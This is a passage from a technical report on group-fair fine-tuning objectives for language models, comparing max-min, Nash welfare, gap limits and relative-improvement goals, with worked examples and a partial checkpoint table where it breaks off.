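Each group's score counts only up to $\varepsilon$ above the lowest score. If three groups score 50%, 60% and 90% and $\varepsilon$ is 20 percentage points, they count as 50%, 60% and 70%. Neither raising nor lowering the third group's score adds anything.

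This removes the incentive to harm the better-served group, but it also removes the limit on the gap. In the dialect example, the new objective selects 90% and 58% at every value of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$, where the original constraint required equality, the objective becomes pure max-min, so only the lowest score counts. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have replaced a hard constraint with a soft penalty. The name "balanced" can therefore mislead, because a developer who trains on this objective with $\varepsilon=0$ could still end up with a large gap.

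Their $J_k$ includes the KL penalty, so a task needs a higher reward to count as equal if the policy has moved further from the reference on that task. MT-GRPO, the algorithm they build on this objective, also accounts for how fast each task is improving.

### Equal error compared with minimax error

The dialect example is a case of a general result. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model with the same error for every group gives no group a lower error than a minimax model does.

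To prove this, let $e$ be the error every group has under the equal-error model. The minimax model minimizes the highest group error, so every group's error under it is at most $e$.

The result requires that both models come from the same set of available models, and it covers only exact equality. Suppose the max-min policy scores 56% and 55%, and another policy scores 64% and 54%. With an allowed gap of $\varepsilon = 10$ points, the second ranks higher under the balanced goal, and speakers of A gain 8 points. By the same reasoning as before, no group can do better under a balanced policy than under the max-min policy by more than $\varepsilon$.

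Diana and colleagues also argue against the goal of equal performance by describing how to construct an equal-error model. The developer first finds a minimax model, then deliberately adds errors for every group that is doing better than the worst-off one. If the developer could make A's answers worse without affecting B's, this would turn 90% and 58% into 58% and 58%.

Equality doesn't always require this second step. In the earlier toy model with losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$, lowering one group's loss raised the other's, and the minimax solution already gave both groups a loss of 0.25. The minimax and equal-performance solutions differ when the better-served group can improve further without making the worst-off group worse off.

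Guaranteeing every group an adequate minimum avoids this difficulty. Diana and colleagues do this by minimising average error subject to a ceiling $\gamma$ on each group's error. The group weights are $p_k+\lambda_k$, where $p_k$ is the group's share of the data and $\lambda_k\ge0$ is the Lagrange multiplier on its ceiling. No weight can be negative, because making one group worse never brings another under the ceiling.

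### Levelling down and the case for equality

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to enforcing equality while preserving as much accuracy as possible. In one of its examples, the most accurate way to equalise recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, is to raise it for the worse-served group and lower it for the better-served one. The paper argues that lowering recall for the better-served group does not directly benefit the worse-served group.

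Diana and colleagues add that the better-served group may not be privileged. Their example is a tool that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home, where most or all of the families may be disadvantaged. If the tool can reach equal accuracy only by making more mistakes about some of these children, equalizing does not shift a benefit from privileged families to disadvantaged ones.

The objection is weaker when one group's good performance harms another. Suppose speakers of both dialects use a model to prepare for an exam with a fixed number of places. If the model becomes a better tutor only for A's speakers, B's speakers win fewer places, even though their own tutoring is as good as before. Lowering A's score would then help them. Similarly, when two parties to a contract each ask a model about its terms, better advice for one can harm the other. But a correct answer to one patient's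 medical question usually doesn't harm other patients. When groups do compete, a developer could measure places won instead of correct answers, and the max-min goal would then reflect the harm too.

Equality is also easier to check from outside. An auditor can check it from the two groups' scores, here 90% and 58%, but has to know what other policies the developer could have trained to tell whether 58% is the best possible score for B. People who complain of discrimination likewise tend to point to how others fared, and seldom know what the organisation could have achieved. This is a good reason to publish gaps, but an auditor can't tell from a gap alone whether the developer narrowed it by helping one group or by harming the other.

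A gap limit can also give developers an incentive to improve performance for speakers of B. Diana and colleagues' result takes the set of available models as fixed, but a developer can enlarge it by collecting more text in dialect B or improving the tokenizer. Under the max-min goal, a developer can stop after reaching the best score for B that the current base model allows. Under a gap limit, a developer whose model still exceeds the limit must either worsen a product that speakers of A use or invest in B. The limit helps B only if the developer invests. Adding the no-harm condition would strengthen the incentive to invest by ruling out levelling down below the reference.

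Equality applies most clearly when groups ask the same questions. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) study models that adapt their answers to a user's social attributes. They cite a model that was right 62% of the time for Obama supporters and 54% of the time for Trump supporters, and argue that access to accepted facts shouldn't depend on such attributes. Since the questions are equally hard for both groups, a model that can answer one user correctly can give the same facts to everyone, so equality doesn't require making answers worse for any group. A gap between two languages or two kinds of puzzle is harder to interpret, because the tasks may differ in difficulty.

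### Maximising the product of group scores

Nash welfare is a softer way to favour badly served groups. It maximises the product of the groups' scores, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \prod_{g} J_g(\pi)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\max_{\pi}\ \sum_g \ln J_g(\pi)$$

The slope of $\ln J_g$ is $1/J_g$, so a point gained by a group at 30% counts three times as much as a point gained by a group at 90%. Because this weight is always positive, the objective never rises when one group gets worse and the others stay the same. It ranks 60% and 60% above 95% and 30% because the first pair has the larger product ($60\times60=3{,}600$ versus $95\times30=2{,}850$), although the second has the higher average. It also ranks 88% and 54% above 56% and 55%, whereas max-min ranks them the other way.

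*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses this goal for preference data labelled by group. In its opening example, half the population values three responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every response has the same average value, and pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair. The product of the two halves' values is 0 for either extreme response and ¼ for the compromise. The example depends on the policy always giving the same response, because a language model that gave each extreme response half the time would also give both halves an expected value of ½.

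Their method first estimates a separate reward function for each group. It assumes that all the functions draw on a few shared dimensions of preference, so that data from one group also help with the others. Then it scores each policy by the lowest welfare that the data leave plausible, and selects the policy with the highest such score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

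$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\ln d}{K}+\ln\frac{K}{\delta}\Big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons from the group with the fewest, $d$ is the number of features the reward functions use, and $r$ is the number of shared dimensions. The factor $C^*$ is larger when the data contain little information about the responses the best policy would give. Quadrupling the comparisons from every group halves the bound if everything else stays the same. Sharing data across groups improves the guarantee only when the number of groups is much larger than $r^2$, so it does little for a model with five groups and three shared dimensions.

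Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for the average, max-min and Nash goals. On this analysis, none of the three is inherently harder to learn from data, although $C^*$ depends on which policy is best and so can differ between goals. They also prove that the Nash policy is approximately Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy can raise one group's value by more than a small percentage without lowering another's. The theory covers linear reward functions and policies that always give the same response to a given prompt, and they tested it in small simulations, not on language models.

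The product also depends on where the scale starts. Accuracy has a natural zero, but a learned reward doesn't. If one policy gave two groups rewards of 60 and 60 and another gave them 95 and 30, the first would have the larger product, 3,600 against 2,850. Adding 200 to every reward would change the products to 67,600 and 67,850, and the second policy would be preferred. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant in advance and note that another choice could change the best policy. A variant called Nash bargaining subtracts a baseline from each group's score before multiplying, so added constants cancel. The developer then has to choose the baseline, which could be the reference policy's score for each group.

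*TriAlign* applies a related objective to a language model with 4 billion parameters. It adds the logarithm of each group's reward to the reward, and subtracts a penalty when the accuracy of one group's answer differs from the average across groups. The logarithm applies to the reward on each question, so the objective isn't exactly the product of the groups' overall scores. On StereoSet, a test of social bias, accuracy for the worst-off group was 77.3% with the full method, 61.3% without the logarithmic term and 68.4% without the penalty. Mean accuracy was also highest with the full method, so the smaller gap didn't come simply from lowering accuracy for better-off groups. The results average only two training runs, and a language model generated the user profiles, so they are modest evidence about real groups.

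The penalty in *TriAlign* could still level down if a developer set it too high. Nguyen and colleagues train with eight simulated users at a time. If one user gets a right answer, which scores 1, and the other seven get wrong answers, which score 0, the average is 1/8, and the right answer incurs a penalty of 7/8 times the penalty's strength. If that strength were above about 1.14, the right answer would end up with a lower score than a wrong one.

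### Parity in the reward model

A developer can also impose equality before fine-tuning, on the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, call their method FARO. They distinguish sensitive attributes, such as gender, from an unrestricted attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in an educational chatbot. Their three definitions all concern $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the response a person actually chose:

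- Demographic parity limits the difference in average $p$ between sensitive groups.
- Equalised odds limits that difference separately among comparisons that the model ranks correctly and comparisons that it ranks wrongly.
- Counterfactual fairness limits the difference within each category of the unrestricted attribute, such as each age band.

Demographic parity usually means equal rates of favourable decisions, but here it is close to equal accuracy, because $p$ measures agreement with people's choices. The version of equalised odds used here does not require equal accuracy. A reward model could satisfy it while ranking 90% of one group's comparisons correctly and 60% of another's, if its confidence when right were the same for both groups, and so were its confidence when wrong.

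FARO trains the reward model with a Lagrangian, increasing the weight on each constraint while the model violates it. To save computation, it compares every other group with one anchor group. With nine groups, this takes 8 comparisons instead of 36, but if each group may differ from the anchor by up to 3 points, two groups may differ from each other by up to 6. The constraint can also lead to leveling down, since lowering $p$ for the better-predicted group reduces the difference.

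Choi and colleagues then ask how far fine-tuning can worsen a disparity $\Delta$ already present in the reference policy. Their bound is

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event changes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Two groups can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change by up to twice that amount. A KL divergence of 0.02 allows the gap to grow by up to 20 percentage points, and at 0.5 the bound allows any gap. A 500-token response reaches 0.5 with an average KL divergence of only 0.001 per token.

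A bound on the gap between group success rates must also use the KL divergence on each group's own prompts. Suppose a group with 1% of the prompts falls from 50% to almost 0%, while everyone else stays at 50%. The divergence averaged over all prompts can be as low as 0.007. Using that average in the formula gives a maximum gap of about 12 points, but the real gap is 50 points. A small average KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large drop for a small group.

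FARO's main theorem states that a fair reward model leads to a policy at least as fair, apart from a small error, as the policy an unconstrained reward model leads to. The proof assumes that a smaller disparity in the reward model always produces a smaller disparity in the policy, which isn't true in general. Suppose the reference policy gives group A its preferred response 20% of the time and group B 80% of the time, and $\beta=1$. If the reward model favours the preferred response by odds of 32 to 1 for A and 2 to 1 for B, the resulting policy gives each group its preferred response 89% of the time. If the odds are 8 to 1 for both groups, A gets its preferred response 67% of the time and B 97%.

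The experiments don't show whether fairness carries over to a fine-tuned policy. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, the demographic-parity version roughly halved the bias score of Gemma-2-2B on ambiguous questions, from 14.7 to 6.8, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 63%. But the reward model chose the answers directly. The baseline was also the original language model, so training any reward model on the same data might account for part of the improvement.

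In the 8-to-1 example, the equal reward model multiplies both groups' odds of a preferred response by eight. Both groups' odds improve on the reference policy by the same proportion, so the new policy keeps the inequality between them.

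## Theory: equal improvement over a reference policy

The relative-improvement goal is for fine-tuning to improve every group equally over the reference policy. Equal improvement can mean multiplying every group's odds of a preferred response by the same number, as in the last example. Improvement can also be measured in points, as a percentage of the group's starting score, or as a fraction of the largest gain possible for that group. The group that gained more by one measure may have gained less by another, so a developer has to choose a measure before deciding whether training treated the groups equally.

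### Three measures of improvement

The absolute gain is a group's performance minus its performance under the reference:

$$\Delta_g(\pi)=J_g(\pi)-J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The percentage gain divides this by the group's starting performance, $\Delta_g(\pi)/J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Han and colleagues divide instead by the most that the group could have gained:

$$\rho_g(\pi)=\frac{J_g(\pi)-J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J_g^*-J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

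Here $J_g^*$ is the best performance that a model of the same class could reach if it served only group $g$. The denominator is the group's headroom, and $\rho_g$ is its share of headroom, the fraction of that possible improvement the group receives. A share of 0 means the group performs the same as under the reference policy, 1 means it reaches $J_g^*$, and a negative share means it performs worse than under the reference policy.

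In the report's opening example, dialect A rose from 70% to 90% and dialect B from 40% to 42%, absolute gains of 20 points and 2 points. But if no model of this kind could exceed 95% on A or 42% on B, then A's gain was 80% of the possible improvement and B's was all of it.

The choice of measure also affects which policy a developer should train. Suppose the reference scores 60% on A and 40% on B. A model trained for A alone could reach 80% on A, and a model trained for B alone could reach 70% on B. A shared model can produce 30 points of improvement in total, divided between the dialects in any way that respects those limits. Making each measure equal gives a different policy:

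| Measure made equal | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain (15 points each) | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Percentage gain (30% each) | 78% | 52% | 26 points |
| Share of headroom (60% each) | 72% | 58% | 14 points |

All three policies average 65%, as does the max-min policy, which scores 65% on both dialects. Equal absolute gains do not change the gap between the dialects. Equal percentage gains widen it, because 30% of a high score is more points than 30% of a low one. Equal shares of headroom narrow it here only because B has more headroom than A.

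Another problem with percentage gains is that they depend on whether the developer counts right answers or wrong ones. In the first row of the table, A's accuracy rises by 25% of its starting value and B's by 37.5%, so B seems to gain more. But A's error rate falls by 37.5% (from 40% to 25%) and B's by 25% (from 60% to 45%), so A seems to gain more. Absolute gains and shares of headroom are the same either way.

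Averaging percentage gains favours weak tasks, whereas equalising them requires larger point gains on strong tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh and colleagues report the average percentage change in accuracy relative to a competing training method, and note that this average is more sensitive to gains on weak tasks. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 100%, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 12.5%. In an experiment with nine tasks, the setting with the highest average percentage change did worse than the competing method on the easy tasks.

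The argument for dividing by headroom is clearest when groups differ greatly in how much they can gain. Suppose dialect A can gain at most 1 point and dialect B at most 40, and each tenth of a point that A gains reduces B's gain by 4 points. Equal absolute gains then give each dialect just under 1 point. Equal shares of headroom give A half a point and B 20. Large differences also occur in real data. Han and colleagues found a tenfold difference in headroom between two groups of workers in census data.

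### Equal gains and the smallest gain

A developer could require exactly the same improvement for every group, or could maximize the smallest improvement. Exact equality is a poor goal on its own because the reference policy satisfies it, with zero improvement for every group, and so does a policy that makes every group 10 points worse.

Requiring exactly equal gains can limit one group's improvement without helping any other group, even when larger equal gains are preferred to smaller ones. Suppose group A can gain at most 2 points, group B can gain 30, and neither group's gain limits the other's. Equal absolute gains would limit B to 2 points. Maximising the smallest gain would allow B to gain all 30, but wouldn't require it.

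For shares of headroom, the two approaches agree when there are only two groups and the loss is convex. Han and colleagues prove this by following the Pareto-optimal policies. At one end, the first group has a share of 1 and the second has less, and at the other end this is reversed. The shares change continuously in between, so some policy gives both groups equal shares. Because that policy is Pareto optimal, no other policy can give both groups a larger share, so none can have a larger smallest share.

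With three groups, exact equality and the max-min rule can give different results. Suppose neither A nor B can gain more than half its headroom without pushing the other below half, while C can reach its own best without making either worse off. Exact equality limits C to half its headroom. The max-min rule allows C to gain all of it, but ranks that outcome no higher than one where C gains only half. Han and colleagues therefore use the lexicographic rule, which would give C all of its headroom.

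### Why no group ends up worse off

Maximising the smallest improvement has a built-in no-harm guarantee, which ordinary max-min training lacks. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximises the smallest share of headroom. Assume that the reference is one of the available policies and that every group has some headroom. The reference has a share of 0 for every group, so

$$\min_g \rho_g(\pi^*)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_g \rho_g(\pi)\;\ge\;\min_g\rho_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})=0$$

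If the smallest share is at least 0, every share is. Each share is the group's gain divided by a positive number, so every gain is also at least 0, which means $J_g(\pi^*)\ge J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every group. This is Han and colleagues' no-harm theorem. The same proof works for absolute and percentage gains.

In the earlier choice between policies X and Y, the max-min rule selected X, which left A's speakers 14 points below the reference. Y improves A by 18 points and B by 14, so the relative-improvement goal selects Y.

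A KL penalty strengthens the guarantee. Suppose the developer maximises the smallest absolute gain minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference again scores 0, so the best policy must score at least 0. Every group therefore gains at least $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the best policy differs from the reference only if it improves every group by at least this penalty.

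Minimising the worst excess loss doesn't protect groups in this way, because it measures each group's distance from its own best and ignores where the group started. The theorem covers group averages, so individual users can still get worse answers, and it doesn't cover groups or skills that the developer didn't measure. It also describes the exact optimum, so if training stops with the smallest share 5 percentage points below the best attainable one, some group can end up worse off unless that best was at least 5%.

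### Training on the shortfall in improvement

The Group DRO loop needs only a small change to pursue this goal. In losses, a group's absolute gain is $L_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})-L_g(\theta)$, so maximising the smallest gain is the same as solving

$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_g q_g\,\big[L_g(\theta)-L_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The loop is the same as before, except that the weights depend on the bracketed term, the group's shortfall in improvement, instead of the raw loss. The reference loss is constant, so it affects the model only through the weights.

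Suppose two groups had losses of 1.3 and 0.6 under the reference policy and now have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. Their shortfalls are −0.4 and −0.1. With equal starting weights and $\eta=1$, the multipliers are $e^{-0.4}\approx0.67$ and $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$, and the new weights are about 0.43 and 0.57. Ordinary Group DRO would give the first group a weight of about 0.60 because its loss is higher. The revised loop gives more weight to the second group because it has improved less.

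To optimise shares of headroom, the developer divides each group's shortfall by its headroom when updating both the weights and the model. If the two groups had headroom of 0.8 and 0.2, each would have gained half of its headroom, so the weights would stay equal. The model update would then count the second group's loss four times as heavily as the first's, because the same improvement is four times as large a share of the second group's headroom.

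Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a version of this loop to choose the mixture of text for pretraining. They trained a small reference model on the default mixture, then trained a second small model, giving more weight to the kinds of text on which it was furthest behind the reference. They averaged those weights over the run and used the result as the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters. *DoReMi* calls the shortfall "excess loss", but measures it against the reference model's loss, not the lowest loss possible for each kind of text.

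Subtracting the reference loss keeps very noisy text from getting too much weight. When text is almost unpredictable, both small models have high but nearly equal losses, so the shortfall is small. The shortfall is also small on very easy text, where both losses are low. The weight goes to text that the reference model has learned and the second model hasn't yet. The large model had a lower loss than a baseline model on all 22 kinds of text, including those whose weight had fallen, so the reweighting didn't improve some kinds at the expense of others.

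However, *DoReMi* doesn't exactly maximise the smallest improvement, because it sets the shortfall to zero on every token (a word or piece of a word) where the second model does better than the reference. If that model is 0.5 worse on one token and 0.5 better on the next, its average improvement is zero, but its average shortfall is counted as 0.25. The weights also varied with the size of the small models. With 280 million parameters, most of the weight went to one collection of web text, and with 1 billion, a different collection gained the most weight.

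MT-GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from *Multi-Task GRPO*, uses another measure of progress. It lowers a task's weight when the following signal is above the weighted average and raises it when the signal is below:

$$I_k+\lambda J_k$$

$J_k$ is the task's reward and $I_k$ is the improvement in its GRPO objective during the latest training step. A small $\lambda$ favours tasks that are improving slowly, and a large one favours tasks with low reward. Ramesh and colleagues added $I_k$ because weights based on reward alone collapsed onto whichever task was currently worst. But $I_k$ compares each step with the one before, so it doesn't measure gains over a fixed reference. It also doesn't distinguish a task that needs more training from one that has reached its limit. If a task has stalled at 30% because the model can do no better, $J_k$ and $I_k$ are both low and the weighting keeps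 favouring that task.

The separate reward term is necessary because the GRPO objective doesn't measure how well the model performs on a task. The advantages are all zero whether every sampled answer to a prompt is right or every one is wrong. These prompts also produce no update to the model, so the chosen task weights may not take effect. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's produce no update. Only a fifth of the prompts that do produce an update then come from the first task. MT-GRPO corrects this by sampling more prompts until those that produce updates match the intended proportions.

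Bad data can still misdirect any of these loops. If a group's answer key is wrong, the model never improves on that group, and the group's shortfall soon becomes the largest. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate worst-case training, and cites a method that discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. This method could also discard the hardest correct examples from a badly served group.

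### Comparing rewards between groups

Accuracy has the same units for every group, but rewards learned from people's choices don't. One difficulty, met earlier with max-min training, is that adding a constant $c_g(x)$ to a group's rewards can change which group appears worst off without changing any predicted choice. Subtracting the reference's reward removes this ambiguity, because the constant appears in both terms:

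$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g+c_g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_g+c_g]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_g]$$

Groups' rewards can also differ in scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a reward difference reflects how consistently people choose. If 90% of a group prefers one response, the difference is $\ln 9\approx2.2$, and if 60% does, it is $\ln 1.5\approx0.4$. A group that splits 60-40 may care little about the choice, or its members may care a great deal and disagree. The same absolute gain in reward can therefore represent different benefits to different groups. Dividing the gain by headroom removes the scale, because multiplying a group's rewards by 3 triples both its gain and its headroom and leaves the ratio unchanged.

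Removing the scale also removes any information it held about how much is at stake. If one group barely notices the difference between its best and worst responses, and another depends on getting the right one, under equal shares both have the same claim to improvement. Han and colleagues recommend shares when groups differ in how much a model can learn about them, and accept absolute gains when other properties matter more.

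Different sets of group rewards can fit the same data about choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under mild conditions, only an affine rule for combining the groups' rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, can rank responses the same way for all of these sets. This rules out the max-min rule and the product of rewards. The researchers favour the plain average, since any other weighted sum counts some people more than others.

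The minimum fails because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which response it selects. Suppose response 1 gives groups A and B rewards of 4 and 1, and response 2 gives each a reward of 2. Max-min selects response 2, whose lowest reward is 2. Adding 5 to all of B's rewards changes none of B's choices, but the rewards become 4 and 6 for response 1, and 2 and 7 for response 2, so max-min selects response 1. The average reward is higher for response 1 in both cases.

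This theorem doesn't cover the smallest gain over a reference, because that criterion evaluates a response using the rewards of other responses too. Suppose the reference gives each response half the time, so the expected rewards for groups A and B are 3 and 1.5. Response 1 changes these by +1 and −0.5, and response 2 by −1 and +0.5. If the new policy has to pick one response, response 1 has the better minimum change. Adding 5 to B's rewards no longer affects this choice, because it also raises B's expected reward under the reference by 5.

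The better response depends instead on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave response 1 only 10% of the time, the expected rewards would be 2.2 and 1.9. Response 1 would change these rewards by +1.8 and −0.9, and response 2 would change them by −0.2 and +0.1, so response 2 would have the better minimum. Ranking policies by their average doesn't depend on the reference, because subtracting a fixed number from every policy's average doesn't change their order. So choice data can support the relative-improvement goal, but only once someone has fixed the reference.

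The developer also has to know which comparisons came from which group. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are at least two types of user, even the ranking of responses by average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. They also write that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question as well as a technical one, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Fixed unequal weights would be compatible with their theorem.

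### What a group's DPO loss measures

DPO builds the reference into the loss itself. Since the policy and the reference are identical before training, every group's loss starts at $\ln2\approx0.693$, and its improvement in loss is $\ln 2-L_g(\pi)$. Minimising the highest group loss therefore gives the same policy as maximising the smallest improvement:

$$\min_\pi\max_g L_g(\pi)=\ln2-\max_\pi\min_g\big[\ln2-L_g(\pi)\big]$$

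GR-DPO is usually described as a max-min method, but it therefore also pursues the relative-improvement goal, with improvement measured in DPO loss.

GR-IPO, a squared-loss variant by Ramesh and colleagues, also starts every group at the same loss. Its loss on a comparison is $\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, which equals $1/(4\beta^2)$ before training, or 25 when $\beta=0.1$. In their experiment with survey answers from five countries, the starting model was less accurate for two of them, a difference that the initial loss can't reflect.

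The groups' losses have a common start but, as the earlier example of divided preferences showed, no common floor. Suppose that 90% of annotators in group A agree on each comparison, and 60% do in group B. Their lowest possible average losses are:

$$L_A^*=-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1\approx0.325$$

$$L_B^*=-0.6\ln0.6-0.4\ln0.4\approx0.673$$

A's loss can fall by 0.368, but B's can fall by only 0.020, to a minimum of 0.673. The highest group loss can therefore never go below 0.673, so once B reaches its minimum, any loss for A up to 0.673 is equally good under GR-DPO's objective. A would reach that level after about 5% of its possible improvement. Even if both groups reached their minimums, the Group DRO loop would keep shifting weight to B, as it does with any noisy group.

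With shares of headroom, a fall of 0.010 for B counts the same as a fall of 0.184 for A, because each is half of what the group could gain. A developer using DPO could therefore replace the raw loss in the loop with

$$-\,\frac{\ln2-L_g(\pi)}{\ln2-L_g^*}$$

and divide the model update by the same headroom. Both groups would then start at 0 and reach −1 at their floors.

The size of the mismatch depends on the measure. A's headroom is about 18 times B's when measured by DPO loss. If a policy starts by giving each response half the time, its agreement with annotators could rise from 50% to 90% for A and from 50% to 60% for B, so by this measure A's headroom is four times B's.

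### Choosing the reference

Changing the reference can change whether the same fine-tuned model counts as helping or harming a group. Suppose the original base model answered 50% of group B's questions correctly, supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. Group B gained 25 points over the checkpoint before reinforcement learning but lost 5 points relative to the base model. A weak reference makes both the no-harm condition and a target for improvement easy to meet.

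Using the checkpoint just before a training stage as the reference shows what that stage did. Using the base model shows the effect of post-training as a whole, and using the previous release shows what existing users will notice. Developers should choose the reference before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick the most flattering one.

A strong reference causes a different problem, since there may be no way to improve on it for both groups. In the earlier toy model, A's loss was $\theta^2$ and B's was $(1-\theta)^2$, and ordinary training on data that came mostly from A settled at $\theta=0.1$. If this is the reference, raising $\theta$ harms A and lowering it harms B. The largest possible minimum gain is therefore zero, so maximizing the minimum gain leaves the model at the reference, with B's loss still at 0.81. Any other reference value between 0 and 1 would also be left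 unchanged.

*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2026) proves a general version of this for predicting how a treatment will affect people, using studies from several sites. With squared error, the model with the best worst-case gain over a baseline is the mixture of the sites' own models that lies closest to the baseline. If the baseline is already a mixture of the sites' models, the solution is the baseline itself.

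Han and colleagues therefore prefer a simple baseline that ignores the inputs, such as always predicting the average. For a test with four options per question, the equivalent would be random guessing, with an expected score of 25%. They advise against using a model that is already a compromise between groups as the reference, such as one trained on everyone's pooled data. Headroom measured from such a model mixes what the groups could gain with the effects of the earlier compromise, and a group that the compromise already favours would have no reason to accept a new one.

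This advice is hard to apply to language models, because the usual reference policy is the kind of model it warns against, one trained by supervised fine-tuning on pooled examples. Random guessing would be a fairer starting point in their sense, but a no-harm guarantee relative to guessing would do little for users of an existing model. One solution is to use two baselines, measuring each group's share of headroom from guessing and separately requiring that no group do worse than under the current model. But in the toy model, the second requirement alone would still keep $\theta$ at 0.1. Helping B would require either making A worse off or using a better base model that eases the conflict.

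### Old gaps

Equal absolute gains preserve the reference policy's gap between groups. If the reference scores 90% for one group and 50% for another because its developers collected little data from the second, a gain of 5 points each leaves the gap at 40 points. A strong KL penalty adds to the problem because, as Choi and colleagues note, staying close to the reference preserves its biases along with its capabilities.

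How serious this is depends on what the developer is responsible for. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model didn't create the original gap between groups, and equal gains are reasonable evidence that its own training didn't favour one group. But a wrong answer affects a patient the same way whichever stage of training caused it, so the groups' performance matters more than their gains when judging the finished product.

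Giving each group the same share of its remaining headroom can narrow the gap between them over several rounds, but only down to the difference between the best performance each group can reach. In the first example, A starts at 60% and could reach 80%, while B starts at 40% and could reach 70%. If each round gives both groups half of their remaining headroom, A moves to 70%, 75% and 77.5%, and B to 55%, 62.5% and 66.25%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, 12.5 and 11.25, and can never fall below 10.

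If the no-harm condition holds exactly in every round of repeated fine-tuning, no group's score ever falls below its score under the first reference policy. But if each release may lower a group's score by 1 point to allow for measurement error, five releases can lower it by 5 points while passing every check. Comparing each release with the first reference policy as well as the latest one prevents this.

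### Estimating headroom

Measuring absolute gains requires testing both the fine-tuned model and the reference policy. Measuring gains as shares of headroom also requires $J_g^*$, which nobody observes directly. The obvious way to estimate it is to fine-tune a separate model for each group, which takes the same extra work as estimating excess loss. An outside auditor usually can't do this without the developer's base model and data.

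Separate training can also underestimate how much a group could have improved. A group with 200 examples may benefit from what a shared model learns from other groups. Suppose the reference scores 40% for this group, its own model reaches 55%, and the shared model reaches 58%. The group then appears to have received 120% of its headroom, which is impossible. More worryingly, if the shared model had reached 54%, the estimate would be an excellent-looking 93%, even if a better training method could have reached 80%. The developer should at least estimate headroom from the best score in any run, including the shared ones.

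Errors grow as headroom shrinks. If the measured gain is off by 1 point, the share is off by 5 percentage points when headroom is 20 points, and by 50 when it is 2 points. Han and colleagues prove a matching result for training: the smallest share under a policy trained on sample data falls short of the best attainable one by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{H_{\min}}\max_g\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

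where $H_{\min}$ is the smallest headroom of any group and $n_g$ is the number of examples from group $g$. (The formula leaves out a factor that grows slowly with the number of groups and the level of confidence.) If the smallest headroom halves, the developer needs four times as much data for the same guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the sampling error is less than a quarter of the smallest headroom. At the standard error of 2.2 points calculated earlier for 500 test prompts, a group with headroom below about 9 points wouldn't meet that condition.

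A group with no headroom has no defined share, and a group with very little can greatly reduce the others' gains. In the example where A could gain at most 1 point and B at most 40, equal shares made B give up 20 points so that A could gain half a point. A developer could instead leave such a group out of the minimum and protect it with the no-harm condition. B could then gain all 40 points while A stayed where it was.

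For DPO loss, repeated annotation can provide an estimate without extra training. If several people from a group judge the same comparisons, their rate of agreement gives the group's loss floor, as in the example with 90% and 60% agreement. This floor assumes a model that could match the group's choices perfectly, so it sets an upper limit on headroom. The real headroom may be much smaller for a language that the base model handles badly, and a low share could reflect the base model's weakness as much as neglect during fine-tuning.

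## Theory: where the goals conflict and when they agree

Suppose a fine-tuning run leaves a developer with five checkpoints, C1 to C5, and only one of them can go to users. The reference scores 0.70 for group A and 0.30 for group B. The best model for A alone would reach 0.90 on A, and the best model for B alone would reach 0.70 on B, so A's headroom is 0.20 and B's is 0.40. Bold marks the best checkpoint on each measure:

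| | A | B | Average | Lowest score | Gap | Smallest absolute gain | Smallest percentage gain | Smallest share of headroom | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |
| C1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | **0.665** | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.13 | **29%** | 33% | 0.27 |
| C2 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.660 | 0.46 | 0.40 | **0.16** | 23% | 40% | 0.24 |
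| C3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 14% | **50%** | **0.20** |
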